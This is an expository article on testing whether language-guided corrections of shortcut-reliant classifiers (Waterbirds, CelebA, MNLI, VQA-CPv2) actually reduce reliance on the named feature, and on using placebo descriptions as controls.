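# Testing whether a language-guided correction removed a shortcut or only made the model more robust

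## Shortcuts, corrections written in words, and two explanations of a gain

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task, so predictions based on it fail when the association changes. For instance, models for diagnosing pneumonia have relied on marks that identify the hospital. In recent years, researchers have begun to repair classifiers that rely on shortcuts by using language-guided corrections. A person or a language model describes the failure in words, such as "the classifier goes by the water in the background", and this description determines which training examples to reweight, edit or generate. The feature it identifies as the cause of the failure is called the named feature. Accuracy usually rises after retraining, but the reason is harder to determine because retraining also tends to involve new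 data, a different balance of classes and further tuning.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes spurious correlations from shortcuts. A spurious correlation is a property of data in which a feature irrelevant to the task correlates with the label. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. An accurate description of a spurious correlation in a dataset may therefore not describe how a model trained on that dataset makes decisions. Models do often rely on such correlations, partly because training supplies only inputs and labels, with no indication of which features should connect them, and partly because the irrelevant feature is often easier to learn.

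### Waterbirds and its four groups

Much of the evidence comes from one image benchmark. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), and in the training set 95% of each kind of bird appears on its usual background. Bird type and background together make four groups. The 4,795 training images fall very unevenly among them, by the counts that Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, give:

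| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Landbird | 184 | 3,498 |

Standard training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes average error over all examples. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on the worst of the four groups. The average is high despite this failure because it weights each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set. A classifier that got every waterbird on land wrong could still have an average accuracy of 98.8%.

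Worst-group accuracy drops the weighting. Writing y for the bird type and a for the background, it is

min over (y, a) of P(prediction = y | bird type y, background a),

which is simply the accuracy on whichever group the model serves worst. A figure like this is only as good as the number of test images in the rare groups. For that reason Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird equally between land and water in the validation and test sets, which hold 1,199 and 5,794 images according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023).

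### How a description becomes a retrained model

A correction starts from the classifier's mistakes. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, collected the validation images that a standard-trained classifier got wrong in each class, ran a captioning model over them, and extracted the words that kept recurring. Among misclassified waterbirds these were words like "forest", "woods" and "bamboo". Some recurring words mean nothing, so they kept a word only if CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, rated it closer to the misclassified images than to the correctly classified ones. "Bamboo" scored 2.85 on this scale and "bird" about zero. (Strictly, such a keyword names the opposite of the shortcut: "forest" turns up because the classifier expects waterbirds to have water behind them.)

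The words then have to be converted into training data. Kim and colleagues used CLIP to compare each image with phrases such as "a photo of a bird in the forest" and assign it to the nearest group. They then retrained the classifier on those inferred labels using Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO, which minimizes the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 62.6% to 90.7%, compared with 89.9% for group DRO with the true group labels.

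Retraining the whole network may be unnecessary. Kirichenko and colleagues tested a standard-trained classifier on birds against plain grey and found 93.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 73.8% on the ordinary test images. Evidently the network had learned to recognize the birds, and the trouble lay in how its last layer weighted bird features against background features. Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), goes like this:

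1. Train a network in the standard way, then freeze everything before the last layer, so that each image becomes a fixed list of numbers.
2. Throw the last layer away.
3. Take held-out images whose groups are known, keep all of the smallest group, and cut the other groups down at random to the same size.
4. Fit a new last layer on this balanced set. This amounts to a logistic regression, with a penalty that encourages it to drop features it does not need.

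They repeated the fit ten times on different random subsets and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. DFR can only reweight features that reach the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before that layer. Retraining on features from all layers significantly improved their results on several benchmarks.

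DFR needs group labels, and a description can supply them. The reweighting method in *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) first compares the classifier's average internal representation of correctly classified images with that of misclassified ones. It then searches image captions for the 200 sentences closest to the difference. For waterbirds, these include descriptions of a duck swimming in the ocean and a seagull on a dock. From the sentences alone, without the images, the language model GPT-4o proposes hypotheses about which attributes the classifier depends on. CLIP scores each image for each attribute, a threshold turns the scores into labels, and the labels are used to select a balanced set of held-out images for retraining the last layer. The method retrains a separate last layer for each hypothesis and, at test time, uses the one whose hypothesis best matches the image. Worst-group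 accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 91.4%.

The same recipe works on text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model write each suspected shortcut both as a description and as a small executable rule. Running the rule over the training set gives the groups for DFR. On CivilComments, a benchmark for detecting toxic comments where mention of a demographic identity is a known shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 58.97% to 71.84%.

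Augmentation uses the description to make new examples instead of rebalancing old ones. *ASPIRE* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2023) began with a sample of training images that a standard-trained classifier got right. A captioning model described each image, and GPT-4 extracted the background and the objects other than the labelled one from the caption. From "a man with two dogs and a sled in the snow", labelled "dog sled", it extracted the man, the dogs and the snow, and suggested a desert as an alternative setting. Image-editing tools then removed one object at a time or swapped the background. If the classifier then got the image wrong, *ASPIRE* recorded the removed object or background as a suspected shortcut. It then fine-tuned an image generator, Stable Diffusion, on the edited images for the most frequent suspected shortcuts, generated new images of each class without them, and retrained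 the classifier on the enlarged set. On four datasets, this raised the worst-group accuracy of earlier training methods by 1% to 38%.

### Two explanations of the gain

Suppose someone names the background as the shortcut, retrains the model, and sees worst-group accuracy rise by twenty points. The intended explanation is that the model now relies less on the background, meaning that its output changes less when the background changes and the bird stays the same. The rival explanation is generic robustness, meaning that more data, better balance, regularization or tuning would have produced the improvement even without the right description. Both can be true at once, and in practice the question is often how much of the gain each explains.

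Worst-group accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a correction removed a shortcut or only made the model more robust. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained a classifier on birds against plain grey, so that its Waterbirds training offered no background to exploit. Its worst-group accuracy on the ordinary test images was 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of the classifier trained on the skewed backgrounds, probably because real backgrounds were unfamiliar to it. The case is not perfectly clean, since its pretraining on the ImageNet photo collection had included some real backgrounds. Still, two models can reach about the same figure for different reasons, so a low score need not mean that a model learned the shortcut. Nor does a higher score necessarily mean that it has stopped using it.

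A large gain is also possible without describing the failure in words. In *SAGE*, Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026) grouped training images by visual similarity, generated extra images for the sparse groups, applied DFR, and reached 89.5% on Waterbirds. Their clusters closely matched the backgrounds, so the procedure may have balanced the background without naming it, which weakens the result as evidence for generic robustness. More direct evidence comes from experiments in which irrelevant guidance worked as well as correct guidance.

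### What changes along with the named feature

The amount of data is the most obvious candidate. ASPIRE adds generated images, and SAGE adds as many as there were real ones. DFR also adds data, because it fits the last layer on validation images that the baseline never trained on. If waterbirds are as common there as in the training set, about 140 of the 1,199 validation images show a waterbird on land, compared with 56 in the whole training set. More examples of a rare group should improve generalization to it regardless of the diagnosis. Ghosh and colleagues motivate ASPIRE by the principle that more data leads to better generalization on minority groups, which is close to the rival explanation. The variety of images also matters, separately from their number. Luo and colleagues note that repeating the same few images encourages overfitting, and Kirichenko and colleagues found that retraining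 the last layer worked significantly better on held-out images than on reused training images.

Balancing the groups also balances the classes. The Waterbirds training set has 3,682 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, and making its four groups equal in size makes each class half of the data. A classifier trained on the original proportions will tend to predict "landbird" when uncertain, which lowers its accuracy on waterbirds against any background. Kirichenko and colleagues found a gap between mean and worst-group accuracy even on test images with grey backgrounds, which give no clue to the class, and they attributed the gap to class imbalance. Equalizing the classes should close some of that gap without using any information about the background.

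Longer training can also raise worst-group accuracy. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a model the standard way, its worst-group accuracy was 6.7% after one pass through the data and 60.0% after 300. Few baselines stop after one pass, so the effect in a typical comparison will be much smaller. But a correction often adds a second round of training, and doubling the dataset doubles the number of updates in every pass. A model that has not finished learning its rare examples will gain from the extra updates alone.

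Regularization, meaning anything that keeps the model from fitting its training data perfectly, has a less straightforward effect. A large network can memorize all 56 waterbirds on land, so its training loss on them is almost zero and giving them more weight changes little. Sagawa and colleagues ran group DRO with the true group labels and strengthened the penalty on large weights, lowering the learning rate only to keep training stable. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 76.9% to 84.6%. On CelebA, a face dataset where the task is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, group DRO did no better than standard training at the usual penalty (both reached 41.1%), but it reached 86.7% at the stronger one. The stronger penalty made standard training worse, lowering its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 21.3%. Regularization therefore doesn't always help, but when a regularized correction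 is compared with an unregularized baseline, much of the gain can come from the penalty.

Tuning is harder to detect because it leaves no trace in the final model. Kirichenko and colleagues observe that virtually all methods in this literature use group-labelled data to choose their settings, including methods that do not train on group labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still does this, choosing both settings and stopping point by the highest worst-group validation accuracy. Choosing settings this way selects directly for the measure being reported. The benefit seems modest for standard training, since a search over penalties and stopping times raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 63.7% for Sagawa and colleagues. The overall training recipe probably matters more. Published figures for standard training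 on Waterbirds range from that 60.0% to the 74.9% of Kirichenko and colleagues, a fifteen-point spread with no correction involved. DFR scores 92.9% in their paper and 88.2% in the comparison that accompanies LADDER, a larger difference than LADDER's reported margin over DFR of about three points.

Finally, augmentation brings in knowledge from the image generator. Generators learn from very large collections of pictures, so their images can include scenery, lighting and viewpoints that the original dataset lacks. A classifier trained on these images could improve on unfamiliar backgrounds for that reason alone. *Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (Yeo, Atanov and colleagues, 2024) controlled for this using a version of Waterbirds in which background predicted bird type perfectly. Stable Diffusion repainted the surroundings while leaving each bird intact, and the control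 used the prompt "nature", which carried no information about the failure. Prompts guided towards the target images consistently did better, so in that experiment the guidance contributed something beyond the generator's general knowledge. Reweighting also brings in outside knowledge, though less of it. In LADDER, CLIP sorts the images into groups before the retraining and afterwards helps to choose which retrained layer handles each test image.

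## What it means for a model to rely on a feature less

Claims that a correction removed a shortcut usually rest on a short argument:

1. After the correction, accuracy rose on the group where the shortcut misleads, such as waterbirds on land.
2. Only lower reliance on the shortcut could have raised it.
3. So reliance fell.

The opening line reports a measurement, which is hard to dispute if the rare group has enough test images. The problem is the word "only". Mohammad and Younis (2026) point out in *HullProbe*, a study of classifiers that recognize ship types, that better calibration or memorization can raise accuracy on minority cases while reliance stays the same.

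### How accuracy can rise without a fall in reliance

Calibration gives the clearest counterexample because it needs no retraining. Suppose a classifier gives a waterbird a 0.9 probability of being a waterbird against a water background and 0.3 against land. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it misclassifies the bird on land. Lowering the cut-off to 0.25 makes it classify the bird correctly on both backgrounds, but swapping the background still changes the probability by 0.6.

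Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, did much the same to real models. They took classifiers from standard training, multiplied the score for each class by a constant, and picked the constants that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 34.5% to 82.8%, which closed about nine-tenths of the gap to group DRO's 88.4%. On Waterbirds, it rose from 76.3% to 81.6%, which closed a little under half of the gap to group DRO's 88.0%. Nothing inside the network changed in either case. They also found that giving the rarer class more weight during training only moved the ordinary model along the trade-off curve that rescaling produces, which directly supports the worry about class balance.

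*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes overfitted models that often scored perfectly on minority groups in training but still relied on the confounding feature in new images. Such memorization is mainly a problem when the evaluation images overlap with the retraining set or nearly duplicate it, so testing on held-out images guards against it.

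A model may also just get better at the task. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) splits the damage from shortcut learning into two processes. The network encodes the spurious feature more strongly, and its encoding of the core feature, which defines the class, degrades. Extra pictures of birds could improve the encoding of the bird without changing the encoding of the background.

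An equation makes the general point. Let h(z) be a model's output, y the correct answer, and h̄(z_core) the output averaged over the spurious feature while the core features stay fixed. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), which concerns models that choose an algorithm for each new problem, derives

E[(h(z) − y)²] = E[(h̄(z_core) − y)²] + E[(h(z) − h̄(z_core))²],

provided that at deployment the spurious feature carries no information about y beyond what the core features carry. The last term is the variation that the spurious feature causes, and a model relies on the feature when this term is positive. The term before it is the error that would remain with that variation averaged out. Total error falls if either term shrinks, so a fall in error cannot identify which of them did.

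Still, the usual inference is often correct. Mohammad and Younis planted shortcuts in ship images, for example by tinting the hull so that its colour correlated with the label in training. They trained models by five methods, from standard training to DFR, then recoloured the images and counted how many correct predictions flipped. With the hull tint, the flip rate was 0.39 under standard training and 0.12 under DFR. Across 35 model configurations and three such shortcuts, flip rate and worst-group accuracy had a correlation of −0.97. These conditions favoured the inference, since the planted shortcut was the models' main flaw and the methods differed mostly in how directly they targeted it. On natural ship photographs, none of six methods that use no group labels lowered the hull's share of the model's sensitivity by more than about 0.04, the smallest change the test could detect. Nobody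 knows the groups in those photographs, so nobody can compute worst-group accuracy or check whether the tight correlation holds there.

### Defining reliance

It helps, then, to define reliance without mentioning accuracy. Take pairs of inputs x and x′ that differ in the named feature and, as far as possible, in nothing else. These are counterfactual pairs, and on Waterbirds one could make them by pasting the same bird onto water and onto land. The reliance of a model f is the mean change in its output over such pairs:

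R(f) = mean of |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where the output is normally the probability of one class. A correction has lowered reliance if R is smaller afterwards on the same pairs.

Taking the absolute value keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) gives the example of a medical treatment that has zero average effect but still matters for predicting outcomes because its effect varies across subgroups. A water background might likewise raise the waterbird probability for gulls and lower it for ducks. A signed mean is still useful when the description implies a direction. Ravuru and Srivastava count a text classifier as exploiting a feature only if removing the feature lowers the probability of the label associated with it. *Quantifying the Reliance of Black-Box Decision-Makers on Variables of Interest* (2024) defines reliance differently,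 replacing the variable with uninformative noise and measuring the resulting error in a model of the decision-maker. This definition suits tabular data, where each variable has its own column, better than photographs.

A model may not rely on a feature even if that feature correlates with a label in its training data. MNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction at an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava edited suspect features out of the sentences and confirmed that the language model BERT relied on nine of ten features and its relative RoBERTa on six. Both models had trained on the same data, but RoBERTa showed no reliance on the features associated with contradiction. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026)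 reports two image classifiers that both detected glasses accurately but relied on different features. Even with specialized tools, it is easy to mistake correlation for reliance. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) describes a case where cars and bicycles tend to appear together in the training images, and many interpretability methods wrongly attribute a "bicycle" prediction to the car.

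A model does not rely on every feature it encodes. DFR changes only the weights that the last layer gives to its input activations, so those activations still contain the same information about the background. A probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from the activations, would therefore detect the background equally well before and after DFR.

A model that reacts to any change in its input can also appear to rely on the particular feature that was changed. Mohammad and Younis swapped parts between ships of different types, and swapping one part flipped the model's decision with probability 0.18 on average. After they subtracted the effect of the same swap between ships of the same type, 0.06 remained. About two-thirds of the apparent reliance was a response to pasted-in parts in general, so R needs a comparison with control edits that leave the named feature unchanged.

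### Did reliance fall, and did the description cause the fall?

Even if R has fallen, the description may not be the cause, because generic regularization can lower reliance too. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a small pattern to a few training images of one class, between 1 and 100 out of 60,000 in the experiment on clothing pictures. They then measured the share of test images whose predicted probability for that class rose by more than 0.1 when the pattern was added. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random noise in the inputs each lowered this share with little loss of accuracy. Neither method requires information about the pattern, but neither eliminated the effect. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each training update, could reduce the effect only by lowering accuracy. Rare patterns are probably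 an easier case for weight decay than a background that matches the label 95% of the time, because a feature that appears in a handful of images does far less to reduce the training loss.

Let R₀ be reliance before the correction, R₁ reliance after it, and Rₘ reliance in a matched control, a second training run that is the same as the correction except that it lacks the right description. R₀ − R₁ measures how far reliance fell, and Rₘ − R₁ measures how much the description contributed. If reliance fell but Rₘ equals R₁, it would have fallen just as far without the right description. The fall may be enough for someone who only wants to deploy the classifier, but someone deciding whether to trust the diagnosis, or whether to pay for more like it, needs the comparison with the control.

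### A model with two weights

A model small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the output one chooses to measure. Let c be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, let s be +1 for a water background and −1 for land, and let

logit = w_c c + w_s s, probability of "waterbird" = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit)).

The original model has weights (1, 2), so the background counts twice as much as the bird. Uniform shrinkage, which a general penalty on weights might produce, halves both. A targeted correction keeps the weight on the bird at 1 and cuts the weight on the background to 0.2. The last row shows a model that has only become better at recognizing birds. All the probabilities are for a waterbird, c = +1.

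| Model | (w_c, w_s) | On water | On land | Probability shift | Decision flips? | w_s / w_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 2) | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.68 | yes | 2 |
| Uniform shrinkage | (0.5, 1) | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.44 | yes | 2 |
| Targeted correction | (1, 0.2) | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.08 | no | 0.2 |
| Better bird recognition | (3, 2) | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.26 | no | 0.67 |

Shrinkage lowers reliance by a third on the probability scale but changes no decisions, so the model still gets every waterbird on land wrong, only with less confidence. If a matched control had produced the shrunken model, about 0.24 of the total 0.6 fall in reliance would have come without the right description, and the description would account for the other 0.36.

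Better bird recognition raises accuracy on waterbirds on land from 0% to 100% without changing the weight on the background. Flipping the background feature s still moves the logit by 4, but it now changes the predicted probability less, because the curve that turns logits into probabilities flattens out near 1. Whether to call this lower reliance is partly a matter of convention, but it is clearly not what describing the background shortcut was meant to achieve.

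Each measure has a limitation. Probability shifts detect changes too small to alter a decision, but they also fall when a model becomes less confident about everything. Decision flips matter most to users and are unaffected by uniform shrinkage, but they can change when the cut-off moves. In the calibration example, the waterbird's classification stopped flipping although the model's response to the background was unchanged. The weight ratio is also unaffected by uniform shrinkage, but it can fall because the numerator shrank or because the denominator grew, and a deep network has no single weight for "background". The practical substitute is to change the core feature too and compare the two effects. Flipping c instead of s moves the probability by 0.22 in the original model, 0.20 after shrinkage and 0.46 after the targeted correction. A claim that a correction was targeted should therefore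 come with the probability shift for the named feature, the shift for the core feature, and the flip rate. If both shifts fall together and the flip rate stays the same, shrinkage is the more likely explanation.

### What a generic penalty does to a shortcut

Weight decay helped against rare patterns, but penalties do not lower reliance dependably. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed a linear model that predicts an outcome Y from three sorts of input. Known concepts C are causes of Y that experts have identified. Unknown concepts U also cause Y, but nobody has labelled them. Shortcuts S go with Y only in the training data. The true relation is

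Y = β_c C + β_u U + noise,

so the ideal weight on S is zero. A pretrained network supplies U and S mixed together, which means that an ordinary penalty has to treat them alike.

The paper compares four penalties. L1 adds up the absolute sizes of the weights, and L2 adds up their squares. EYE combines the two in a way that favours known concepts, and causal effect regularization is a version of L2 that penalises inputs more heavily when their estimated effect on Y is small. The first proposition states that L2 and its causal variants never give the shortcut a larger weight than unpenalised training would, and that L1 and EYE offer no such guarantee. In the proof, the L2 penalty adds a positive amount to the denominator of each fitted weight, for the legitimate feature U as well as the shortcut S, so the model loses legitimate evidence along with the shortcut.

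This guarantee does not extend to S itself, because the denominators in the proof belong to combinations of U and S. Shrinking the weights on all of these combinations can still raise the weight on S. Suppose Y = U, where U and S each have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Without a penalty, least squares puts a weight of 1 on U and 0 on S. With an L2 penalty of strength 0.6, the weights become 0.5 and 0.25, because spreading the weight across two correlated inputs reduces the sum of squared weights.

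The counterexample for L1 is a shortcut that correlates perfectly with an unknown concept, so that only the sum of their two weights affects the predictions. An unpenalized fit might divide the sum equally, but L1 permits a solution that puts all of it on the shortcut, doubling the shortcut's weight. In one of their synthetic experiments, Hong and colleagues used a shortcut that L1 actively favored. They generated outcomes from Y = 4C₁ − ½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂ and built a shortcut S = −½C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, which could replace both unknown concepts. On standardized inputs, a weight of about 2.3 on S incurs a smaller L1 penalty than weights of 1 and 2 on U₁ and U₂, and the L1 fit relied on S instead of the two concepts.

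To measure dependence on the shortcut, they fed each model 100 random values of S and took the standard deviation of the outputs, which is close in spirit to R. When S came only from known concepts, every penalty worked. When S came partly from unknown concepts, L1, L2 and EYE all increased the dependence, which for L2 sits badly with the proposition. A further experiment varied how strongly S correlated with U in training and then broke the link at test time. Training error was practically zero throughout, while the mean squared test errors were:

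| Correlation of U and S | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 | 0.00 |

With almost no correlation, L2 removed nearly all of the error. At a correlation of 0.41, the error with L2 was six times the error with no penalty. Causal effect regularization worked throughout, but Hong and colleagues had set its estimates by hand, so the penalty already encoded which input was the shortcut. This makes it comparable to a correct description, and the other penalties comparable to generic regularization. The wide gap between them is decent evidence that naming the feature can matter, at least in linear models and when the name is certainly right.

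Results on real data were mixed. One test used coloured digits whose colour matched the label in training and contradicted it in testing. Raising the penalty strength from 0.001 to 0.1 improved AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks examples, by nearly 0.9. On a version of MNLI in which negation words revealed the answer, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut but also worsened its predictions.

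Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, explain the L2 result more fully. They keep the spurious part of an input, such as the blue background behind a boat, replace the core part with an unrelated one, such as a truck, and measure how closely the model's output still follows the original label. In linear regression with ample data and no penalty, the output hardly follows it. As the L2 penalty grows, this dependence rises at first and declines only once the penalty is shrinking the whole output, much as in the (0.5, 1) model above. Under their assumptions, the penalty that gives the lowest error on ordinary test data lies in the range where the dependence is still rising. Tuning on ordinary validation data would therefore tend to pick a penalty that makes the model rely on the spurious feature more than it would with no penalty.

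### Legitimate evidence, and descriptions that fit two features

R is defined on the assumption that the output should not change when the named feature does. That holds for the background in a photo of a bird, but not for every feature called spurious. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate the cases with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the correct label would change if the feature did. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. For example, a sentence saying that a sum will not grow contradicts one saying that it compounds over time, but removing the "not" removes the contradiction. Even an ideal model has to respond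 to "not", so an R of zero for that word would be a defect.

One fix is to compare the change in the output with the change in the correct answer by averaging |[f(x) − f(x′)] − [y(x) − y(x′)]| over the pairs, where y is the correct answer, coded as 0 or 1. For a true shortcut, the second bracket is zero and the formula reduces to R. This method requires someone to label the edited inputs. Joshi and colleagues suggest holding the feature fixed and varying its context to see whether the feature alone sways the model, but they warn that the new context brings difficulties of its own. They tested RoBERTa on pairs of sentences that share most of their words but where the second does not follow from the first. It got 93.6% right on such pairs from MNLI and 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a test set built for this purpose. The gap is partly due to HANS using constructions that are rare in MNLI.

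The same difficulty arises with ship classifiers. By Mohammad and Younis's measure, the hull accounted for 46% of a classifier's sensitivity, but some types of ship have distinctive hulls, so the hull can be legitimate evidence of a ship's type. When they grafted the hull of one type onto a ship of another, the classifier predicted the superstructure's type 73% of the time and the hull's type 4.8% of the time. A description that calls the hull a shortcut could therefore be wrong, even though the classifier is sensitive to the hull.

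Other descriptions fit two features. "Water in the background" could mean a blue colour or the texture of waves, which appear together in most photographs. Ravuru and Srivastava had the same problem with text, because one sentence often contains several suspect features. By default they removed all of these features together, which shows that the group matters but not how much each feature does. For toxic comments they also ran a stricter version that removes one feature and preserves the rest.

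Whether reliance appears to fall can depend on which features are edited. If the background in the two-weight model is split into colour and texture, each with a weight of 1, a correction might move the weight from colour to texture, giving 0 and 2. For a waterbird on water, changing the colour alone moves the probability by 0.22 before the correction and by 0 afterwards, so reliance on the background seems to have vanished. But changing colour and texture together moves it by 0.68 both before and after. Editing each candidate feature separately, and then all of them at once, shows that the weight has moved to another feature.

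## Controls that give the correction a wrong or irrelevant description

Measuring Rₘ requires a second training run that differs from the correction only in lacking the right description. One way to do this is to keep the procedure the same but replace the description with a placebo, which is a wrong, random or irrelevant description. If the placebo raises accuracy as much as the real description does, the improvement did not come from the real description's content.

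The gain in accuracy splits in the same way as the fall in reliance. Write A₀ for accuracy after standard training, A_p for accuracy after the correction with a placebo, and A_d for accuracy after the correction with the real description:

A_d − A₀ = (A_p − A₀) + (A_d − A_p).

The description deserves credit only for A_d − A_p, and the verdicts on accuracy and reliance can differ.

A single placebo run may be unusually good or bad, so it helps to do several. If the real description were no better than a randomly drawn placebo, it would beat a full set of 19 placebos only one time in twenty.

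A placebo control gives a component wrong or irrelevant input, whereas the more familiar ablation removes the component. On Waterbirds, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that worst-group accuracy fell from 92.5% to 89.6% without a pretraining stage that teaches the network to ignore randomized backgrounds. But the run without that stage also had less training, which could explain part of the drop. A placebo would keep the stage and give it the wrong images to match.

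### Placebos for reweighting

When a description is only used to sort training examples into groups, the simplest placebo is to shuffle the group labels within each class. In the Waterbirds training set, 56 waterbirds would still be labeled "land" and 1,057 would be labeled "water", but only about three of the 56 would actually have a land background. Shuffling preserves the number of groups, their sizes, the class balance and the training method, and removes only the link between the group label and the background.

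Suppose the correction then cuts every group down to 56 images. With the true labels, half of the 112 waterbirds in the balanced set appear on land. With shuffled labels, only about 6 of them do, and about 6 of the 112 landbirds appear on water. Both sets contain 224 images, half from each class, so if the true labels give a better classifier, neither class balance nor the amount of data can explain it. Image difficulty still could, because the set built with true labels contains more of the waterbirds that the original model tends to get wrong, and extra training on hard images may help for reasons unrelated to the background.

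Shuffling the group labels doesn't work as a placebo if the data are already balanced, as the Waterbirds validation images that DFR uses are. Any random selection from that set breaks the link between bird and background. If a run with shuffled labels matched DFR there, the group labels would be unnecessary, but balancing the background might still explain the improvement. Testing this requires shuffling labels on data that still contain the shortcut.

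Shuffling also skips the step from words to groups. To test that step, one can name a feature that is absent from the data, such as "snow in the background". CLIP will still score every image for snow, and a threshold will turn the scores into groups. This control uses the same image scorer and thresholding as the real correction, and its groups are also visually coherent, since images with high snow scores will resemble each other in some way. The risk is that this resemblance is related to the true backgrounds. Pale, open scenes may well score higher for snow, and more of them probably show water than forest. If the placebo groups overlap with the true backgrounds, the placebo partly applies the real correction, so it is worth comparing the two before training. One can also move the threshold until the group sizes match those of the real correction.

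With text, an absent feature can fail as a control in a different way. If executable rules define the groups, as in Ravuru and Srivastava's method, a rule for a word that never occurs is false for every text. Half of the groups are then empty, and the reweighting only balances the classes. A better placebo would be a word about as common as the suspected shortcut but equally frequent in every class.

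### Placebos for augmentation

For generated images, a placebo prompt varies an attribute unrelated to the failure. If the real prompts specify waterbirds in forests, the placebo prompts might specify waterbirds facing left or with their beaks open. The number of new images per class, the generator and its outside knowledge, any filtering, and the extra training all stay the same. The "nature" prompt that Yeo and colleagues used as their control is close to a placebo prompt. For language models, *CRAFT* (2026) describes a comparison between training examples written for diagnosed weaknesses and randomly targeted ones, with the quantity, the model that writes the answers and the style of the answers held fixed.

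Placebo prompts that don't specify a background can still vary it, because image generators fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Given the prompt "a gull facing left", a generator may put a beach behind the bird in one image and a car park in the next. If such a placebo works as well as the real prompts, either background variety made no difference or both sets of images supplied it. Editing only the bird in the original images avoids this problem, as does specifying the backgrounds in the placebo prompts in their original proportions, 95% usual and 5% unusual.

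### Random regions in visual question answering

The clearest historical case comes from visual question answering, where a model chooses an answer to a question about an image. Models for this task often ignore the image. If "no" is the usual answer to some type of question in training, a model can do well by answering "no". The VQA-CPv2 benchmark exposes this shortcut because the common answers to each type of question differ between its training and test sets.

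By 2019, two methods, HINT and SCR, had improved results on VQA-CPv2 by training models to attend to image regions that people had identified as relevant. HINT ranks image regions by how strongly each affects the correct answer's score, and penalizes the model when this ranking disagrees with a human one. SCR penalizes the model when an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one, or when the most important region favours a wrong answer. HINT's human guidance came from attention maps, while SCR's came from people's written explanations of the answers, so SCR is close to a language-guided correction. However, these explanations identify what the model should use, not the shortcut it should avoid.

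Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, reran both methods with placebos. They started from the same pretrained model, called UpDn, and fine-tuned it on the examples that had human guidance, about 9% of the data for HINT. For irrelevant guidance they inverted the human scores, replacing each importance score s with 1 − s. For random guidance they drew each region's score uniformly between 0 and 1, either once or afresh on every pass through the data. They also tried a penalty that uses no regions at all and pushes the scores of all answers, including the correct one, towards zero. Averaged over five runs, the accuracies on VQA-CPv2 were:

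| Guidance | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant regions | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random regions, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random regions, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

The original model scored 84.0% in training and 40.1% on the test. With the penalty that uses no regions, applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, the model scored 78.0% in training and 48.9% on the test. By the formula above, HINT gained 8.1 points in total, and random regions account for 8.0 of them.

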